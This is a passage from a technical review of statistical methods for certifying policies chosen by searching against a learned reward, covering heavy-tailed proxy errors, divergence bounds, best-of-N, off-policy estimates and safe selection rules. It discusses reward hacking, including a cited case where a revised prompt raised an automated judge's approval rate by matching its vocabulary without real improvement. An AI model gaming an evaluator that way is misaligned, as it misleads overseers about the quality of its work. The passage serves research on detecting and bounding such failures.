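The bound depends heavily on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table compares best-of-N selections when the proxy contains only error, giving the average error in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

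| Distribution of errors | N = 16 | N = 256 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| *Bound for sub-Gaussian errors* | *1.9* | *3.0* | *4.1* |
| Exponential | 2.4 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| Square of an exponential | 2.5 | 8.3 | 21.3 |
| Worst case for a known standard deviation | 2.7 | 11.3 | 70.7 |

The last row is close to a bound that Tang and colleagues use, which assumes nothing about tails. The policy's average error is at most the root-mean-square error under the reward model's training distribution, multiplied by the root-mean-square ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. For best-of-N, if the training responses came from the starting policy, that multiplier is $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, which grows like $\sqrt{N/2}$, whereas the sub-Gaussian bound grows like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Tang and colleagues note that the root-mean-square error usually can't be determined from preference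 labels either, because it depends on the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does not limit a policy's average error. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's responses have an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy that gives such responses with probability $10/t$, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 10 to the average error. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy gives these responses 1% of the time and its divergence is 0.15. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, its divergence is only 0.0003. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, adding 10 to their average would require a divergence of at least 50.

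It is uncertain whether real reward models behave like this. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models on thousands of responses, and the scores mostly looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and a proxy gain of only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and measured the proxy reward rather than its error.

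*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely than the KL divergence does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the starting policy. In the example above, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as $t$ goes from a thousand to a million, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as $1/t^3$, and that the reward of best-of-N grows at most like a power of $\ln N$ for the same class.

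The errors may also have a nonzero average $b$ under the starting policy. The bound on the chosen policy's error then becomes $b + \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ now describes the spread around $b$. This constant cancels when the developer compares the new policy with the old one on the same prompts, but not when the prompts change. For example, if a reward model scores recipes accurately but legal advice too high, its average error rises when more users ask legal questions, even if the policy stays the same.

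Errors that average zero at every level of true reward can still lead a search to pick mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy has no error for responses with a true reward above 1 or below −1, and normal errors with a variance of 4 for those in between. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. However high the minimum score is set, the average true reward of the responses that reach it stays below 1. If the errors had been independent of true reward, that average would have grown without limit as the minimum rose.

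### Labels on the chosen policy's own responses

The simplest way to avoid all these assumptions is the held-out test from the section on data splitting, in which people judge the chosen policy's responses to fresh prompts. The average judgement doesn't use a reward model, so it has neither fitting error nor systematic error from the proxy. It still has evaluation error, which an ordinary confidence interval accounts for.

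In the example with 100 policies, suppose individual judgements have a standard deviation of 1. Then 400 judgements give an interval of about $0 \pm 0.1$ for the winner, compared with $2.5 \pm 0.2$ from the proxy. The interval from the judgements would be no wider if the divergence had been very large or the proxy's errors heavy-tailed.

The labels have to come from the chosen policy's responses, because a labeled sample from the starting policy may include few responses of the kind the search selects. In some cases, estimators can correct for this shortage by reweighting logged labels. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore keep the score that selects a response separate from the reward that evaluates it.

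The proxy can still reduce the number of labels needed. The developer averages the proxy reward over a very large number of the chosen policy's responses, then adds the average of true reward minus proxy reward over the labeled responses. In the example, this gives $2.5 - 2.5 = 0$. The estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is, and its noise depends on how much the proxy's error varies from response to response. If the standard deviation of that error is 0.5, 100 labels give the same precision as 400 without the proxy.

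Fresh labels correct the proxy's errors only if the new judge doesn't share them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Running the same judge on new inputs would have confirmed the 80%. Human annotators can cause the same problem. If they prefer confident answers when comparing responses for the reward model, they will probably also rate a confident policy too highly in the final evaluation.

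An accurate average can also conceal rare catastrophic responses. If a policy gives one such response per 10,000 prompts on average, a sample of 1,000 labeled responses will contain none about 90% of the time. When one catastrophic response matters more than thousands of ordinary ones, the true reward itself is heavy-tailed, and the usual interval for its average is unreliable.

Developers often use new labels to retrain the reward model and then search again. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the growth of the gap between proxy and true reward, but each round helps less than the one before. Each new search produces a different policy, so an interval for its value requires another set of labels.

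## Procedures with guarantees for policies found by search

A developer who can collect fresh labels on the chosen policy's responses needs little more than an ordinary confidence interval. But often the only labels come from a log of what the old policy did, or the search produces several policies and the developer wants to test them all. Most procedures for these two cases keep the old policy unless a confidence bound shows that the new one is good enough.

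### One search and one test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an early procedure. The procedure starts with a log of episodes, each a series of actions by the old policy and the reward that followed.

1. Put a fifth of the episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for a single candidate policy. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the later test, the search takes the one with the highest predicted value.
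3. Use the test set to compute a 95% lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. If the bound reaches a level fixed in advance, such as the old policy's value, adopt the candidate. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

Since the log records what happened under the old policy $\pi_0$, the test has to reweight it. An episode with actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_T$ gets the weight

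$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as the policy that collected the data counts double, so the weighted average reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value.

The weights are often very uneven, which makes it hard to compute a reliable bound. Thomas and colleagues compared three kinds of 95% bound on simulated data with a similarly heavy tail. A bound that needs no approximation was far too cautious, with no errors in 100,000 trials. The other two bounds have only approximate guarantees. The one from Student's t-test was cautious with small samples and approached the allowed 5% error rate as the sample grew, while the bootstrap bound stayed near 5% throughout.

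With few episodes, the search tends to find a candidate that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. This wastes the attempt, though the guarantee still holds. The paper's remedy is to search only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and to use cross-validation to decide how far the mixture may move from the old policy. With the most cautious bound, this cut the number of episodes needed for an improvement from 900 to 400 in Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill.

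### Repeated attempts

Thomas and colleagues also designed a version that runs repeatedly, called Daedalus. Each approved policy can replace the old one and collect the data for later searches. The 5% limit applies to each attempt, so over $k$ attempts the chance of approving at least one bad policy can be as high as $k$ times 5%, or 50% for ten attempts.

The original paper put this limit at twice the single-attempt rate, regardless of the number of attempts. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to $k$ times that rate for $k$ attempts. With a 5% rate per attempt, the limit for ten attempts is 50%. The figure would be 40% if the attempts were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure still holds. A developer who plans ten attempts can limit the total to 5% by testing each candidate at the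 0.5% level.

After a failed test, Daedalus keeps the test data and adds to it. Each individual test still has its promised error rate, because the next candidate comes from the training data alone. After a success, Daedalus discards the test data, because the approved policy generates new training data, which makes later candidates depend on the test data that approved it.

A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the data and loses the proof. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small, and used this variant in their repeated experiments. It wrongly approved policies less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, and never in a small grid world or in an advertising task built from a company's real data. (The advertising task had only ten trials.)

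### The same design for language models

Multiplying the ratios works poorly for long responses. Suppose a new language model makes each token either 10% more or 10% less likely than the old model did, and both cases are equally common in the log. Over 1,000 tokens, the average squared weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Roughly 21,000 logged responses then provide as much information as one fresh response from the new model.

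Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, avoid the weights by generating new responses. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, both from human comparisons. The search maximizes the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. Evaluating the same prompts repeatedly during the search makes the candidate look safer than it is, so the pessimistic estimate makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test. In that test, the candidate answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the procedure returns the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models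 with high probability.

"Safe" here means safe according to the cost model's scores, so the held-out test misses any kind of harm the cost model overlooks. Like rewards, costs learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so a developer has to set one in some other way before a limit on average cost means anything.

### Searching for a policy that will pass

A new policy can be better than the old one and still fail the test because the estimate of its improvement is too noisy. This is likely when the two policies differ greatly, since few logged decisions then match what the new policy would have done. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) takes the later test into account during the search.

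The method uses the training data to predict the mean and variance of each person's outcome under each treatment. For any policy, these predictions give the expected improvement and the standard error that the test will have. Dividing the expected improvement by the standard error gives the expected z-score. The method then finds the policies on the frontier, where a larger expected improvement means a lower expected z-score.

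With one treatment and a control, the frontier has a simple form. Suppose the old policy treats person $i$ with probability $p_i$, the predicted effect of treatment is $\tau_i$, and $\eta_i$ is the variance of an estimate of that effect from the person's single logged outcome. With $n$ people in the test set, the new probability of treatment is

$$p_i + \frac{n\zeta}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau_i}{\eta_i},$$

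cut off at 0 and 1. The number $\zeta$ sets how far the policy moves. Small values change treatment mainly for people whose benefit is easy to measure, and large ones treat everyone with a positive predicted effect.

Suppose an old policy assigns treatment by tossing a fair coin, and two people's outcomes each average 1 with treatment and −1 without. The standard deviation is 1 for the first person's outcomes and 0.1 for the second's. A new policy that always treats both has an expected z-score of about 2. One that always treats the second person but treats the first with a probability of only 50.5% has an expected z-score of about 10, although its improvement is roughly half as large.

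Bastani and colleagues suggest setting $\zeta$ just below $2\lambda/z^2$ to get an improvement of $\lambda$ with an expected z-score of at least $z$. An expected z-score equal to the test's cutoff gives a 50% chance of passing. For a cutoff of 1.96, an 80% chance requires an expected z-score of about 2.8.

### Why aiming at the test does not corrupt it

It may seem that a search for policies likely to pass would produce false successes. It doesn't, provided that the search has no access to the treatments and outcomes in the test set. The search may use the test participants' characteristics, such as their ages. Once those and the training data are fixed, the policy is fixed too, as in the proof for data splitting. If $\pi^o_t$ and $\pi_t$ are the old and new probabilities of giving someone treatment $t$, and $\mu_t$ is that person's average outcome under it, the reweighted outcome averages

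$$\sum_t \pi^o_t\cdot\frac{\pi_t}{\pi^o_t}\cdot\mu_t = \sum_t \pi_t\,\mu_t,$$

which is the person's expected outcome under the new policy. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the search chose the policy.

The search can favor policies whose improvement is easy to measure, but not policies with lucky test outcomes. If no policy is better than the old one, the chosen policy has an expected z-score of zero or less, and it passes a one-sided 5% test no more than about 5% of the time. The developer must choose one policy before the test, because trying several values of $\zeta$ on the test data and keeping one that passes would bring back the selection problem.

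### Vaccine reminders and refugee placement

Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a trial of flu vaccination reminders with about 680,000 pharmacy patients, 22 different text messages and a control group. They trained their prediction model on 474,667 patients and tested policies on another 203,429. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the highest predicted effect would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test set, the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the frontier achieved a similar increase that was significant at the 95% level, and another achieved about half that increase, significant at the 99% level.

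The model's predictions were also far too optimistic for the frontier policies. The method did make the test more precise, by keeping assignments closer to the trial's random ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the trial's assignments was 0.045 for the simple policy, 0.074 for the first frontier policy and 0.361 for the second.

The two highlighted policies are named after the confidence level at which they passed, which suggests that they were chosen after the test results were known. Neighboring policies on the frontier have similar errors, so this selection probably has little effect, but a developer who wanted the stated guarantee would have had to fix $\zeta$ before seeing the test results.

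A second experiment simulated where an agency settled 33,782 refugees and whether they found work. When location made no difference to who found work, no policy on the frontier passed the test, although the prediction model predicted large gains. When the match between person and place mattered slightly, the policy with the highest predicted value failed the test, but frontier policies with similar gains passed at levels of up to 99%.

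Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (*Policy Learning with Abstention*, 2025) also keep part of the old policy, but decide case by case when to use it. They use half of the data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all others whose estimates are close to it. They then modify each of these close policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the top one, and use the second half to choose among the modified policies. A default, such as the old policy or a human expert, handles the cases where the chosen policy abstains. To guarantee an improvement, they test several candidates on held-out data and divide the allowed error by the number of candidates.

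### Certifying a whole list of settings

Sometimes the search leaves a list of possible settings for one trained model, such as score thresholds for a classifier that reports tumors. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general procedure for finding the settings that meet a stated limit on risk, such as an error rate of at most 10%.

1. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit.
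2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from calibration data that played no part in training the model. A small p-value means that the observed risk would be surprisingly low if the setting broke the limit.
3. Apply a correction, such as Bonferroni, that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5%. The rejected hypotheses correspond to the certified settings.

With probability at least 95%, every certified setting meets the limit. The developer can therefore deploy any of them, even one chosen for its performance on the same calibration data. If no setting passes, the procedure returns none.

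Suppose a developer tests 20 settings on 1,000 calibration examples, with an error limit of 10%. With Bonferroni and an exact binomial test, a setting passes if it makes at most 73 errors. If the developer can say in advance which settings are most likely to be safe, testing in a fixed order is less strict. The developer starts with the setting most likely to be safe, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A setting can then pass with up to 84 errors. This needs no further correction, because a bad setting can be certified only if the first bad setting in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

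Best-of-N has a natural order for testing, since small values of N stay closest to the starting policy. A developer could test whether N = 2 improves on N = 1, then N = 4, and so on. However, a failure at N = 2, where the improvement may be too small to detect, ends the procedure even if N = 16 would have passed easily.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) presents the same framework for settings that a developer chooses after training. The list of settings can come from any search, as long as the search did not use the calibration data and the developer deploys only a certified setting. The paper also covers e-values and an alternative correction that controls the false discovery rate, which here means the expected share of certified settings that break the limit. This correction usually certifies more settings but, like FCR control, gives little protection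 to a developer who deploys only one.

### Evaluating best-of-N from a log

Schweisthal and colleagues combine a lower bound with reweighting to choose N for best-of-N. For each prompt, their log contains one response drawn from the starting model and that response's true reward, such as whether the answer was correct or the user liked it. The developer can draw more responses from the model but can't get their true rewards, and doesn't know the probability of any response. Many companies face these limits when they use another company's model through an interface.

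Reweighting the log requires the ratio between a response's probability under best-of-N and its probability under the starting model. For a trained policy this would require both probabilities, but best-of-N selects by rank alone. If $u$ is again the response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and no two responses tie, the ratio is the density used earlier to calculate the divergence of best-of-N:

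$$w_N = N u^{N-1}.$$

For N = 256, the median response has a weight of nearly zero. A response that outscores 99% of responses has a weight of about 20, and the largest possible weight is 256.

The developer estimates the ranks by drawing a pool of $M$ extra responses to each prompt. If $L$ of them score below the logged response, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w_N = N\,\binom{L}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$

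The fraction is the share of groups the logged response would beat, where each group is $N-1$ rivals from the pool. This estimate is unbiased for any pool with at least $N-1$ responses, and the same pool can be used for every value of $N$.

A simple estimate of the policy value is the average of the logged true rewards multiplied by these weights. The doubly robust estimate also uses a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts true rewards:

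$$\hat V_N = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat m_N(x_i) + \hat w_N(x_i,y_i)\big(r_i - \hat\mu(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_i$ is the true reward of the logged response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and $\hat m_N(x_i)$ is the average predicted reward of the best-of-N winners, over all groups of N responses from the pool and the log. The second term adds the weighted prediction errors. On average it equals the predictor's error on the responses that best-of-N would select, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is bad, provided the developer fitted the predictor and the proxy on other data. A good predictor makes the estimate less noisy.

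Applying the same weights to logged comparisons between pairs of responses gives an estimate of how often a best-of-N response would beat an ordinary one from the starting model. This estimate does not assume that a single reward explains people's preferences.

### The safe choice of N

The most direct rule picks the N with the highest estimated value, which exposes the developer to the winner's curse. The safe rule uses lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1. If $\hat\Delta_N$ is the estimated improvement and $\hat s_N$ its standard error, the bound is

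$$\hat\Delta_N - c\,\hat s_N.$$

The multiplier $c$ makes the lower bounds for all candidate values of N hold at once with a nominal probability of 95%, so the developer may pick the highest one. Simulation gives $c$, as for other largest-error intervals, but here the noise comes from multiplying each prompt's deviation from the average by a random normal number. The rule selects the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

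Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, the probability that the selected policy is at least as good as the starting model approaches 95% or more. They also prove that the loss from being cautious shrinks to zero as the log grows, so the rule eventually does as well as the best N on the list.

In a simulation with 4,096 logged responses, the proxy greatly overrated some rare, bad responses, and the best N was 8. Always using N = 256 lowered the average true reward by 0.388. The safe rule with the doubly robust estimate raised it by 0.067, out of a possible 0.071, and did no harm in any of 300 repetitions.

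### Results on school mathematics

The experiments on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, were harder. Schweisthal and colleagues used 3,500 questions to fit the reward predictor, 3,973 for the log and 1,319 to measure the selected policies' accuracy. In each repetition, they revealed whether one stored response per logged question was correct. The candidate values of N were the powers of two from 1 to 256.

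The table shows results for the model Qwen3.5-4B with the proxy OASST over 100 repetitions. The best choice was N = 1, so no rule could do better than match its accuracy. A repetition counts as harmful if the selected N gave lower accuracy than N = 1.

| Rule | Mean change in accuracy, percentage points | Harmful repetitions | Median N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use N = 256 | −1.50 | 100% | 256 |
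| Highest predicted reward, without true rewards from the log | −0.28 | 100% | 4 |
| Highest estimated value, simple weighting | −0.84 | 77% | 32 |
| Highest estimated value, doubly robust | −0.82 | 73% | 64 |
| Safe rule, simple weighting | 0.00 | 1% | 1 |
| Safe rule, doubly robust | −0.19 | 14% | 1 |

The safe rule prevented most of the harm, but it also gives up some improvement when best-of-N works well. With a better proxy, called Skywork, N = 256 was never harmful, and the gains in accuracy were as follows, in percentage points:

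| Starting model | Always use N = 256 | Safe rule, doubly robust | Safe rule, simple weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 23.7 | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Simple weighting did the least harm with the bad proxy largely because its estimates are so noisy that the rule often stays at or near N = 1. For Qwen with the OASST proxy, the 95% interval for the value at N = 256 extends about 36 percentage points either way under simple weighting and about 11 under the doubly robust method. Both margins are much larger than the 1.5 points at stake.

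### Why 14% is more than 5%

At a nominal level of 95%, the safe rule should do harm in at most 5% of repetitions. With 100 repetitions, the observed 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Part of it may come from how the experiment counts harm, since an N that is slightly better in general could be slightly worse on the 1,319 test questions. But the doubly robust intervals were also too narrow. At N = 256, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 85% of repetitions for this pair of model and proxy, and in 75% to 90% across all six pairs.

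The cause is a shortage of relevant data. At N = 256, the weights are so uneven that the 3,973 logged responses carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. If 95% of the responses that best-of-N selects are correct, a sample of 25 contains no wrong answer about 28% of the time. In those samples, the estimated value is too high and its standard error is too small, because the rare failures are missing. Choosing the highest lower bound favors such estimates. When Schweisthal and colleagues added N = 512 to the list, the effective sample size there was about 10, and the harm rate of the doubly robust safe rule rose from 14% to 33%.

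This is consistent with the theorem, which keeps the list of candidate values fixed while the log grows without limit and does not specify a sample size at which the harm rate must be close to 5%. Without ties, the effective sample size is roughly $2n/N$ for large N, so doubling N requires about twice as many logged responses for the same precision. At N = 256, a developer would need about 128,000 logged responses to match the precision of 1,000 equally weighted ones.

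If people can still judge new responses, a direct test of best-of-256 on 1,000 fresh prompts needs only 1,000 labels, one for each winner.
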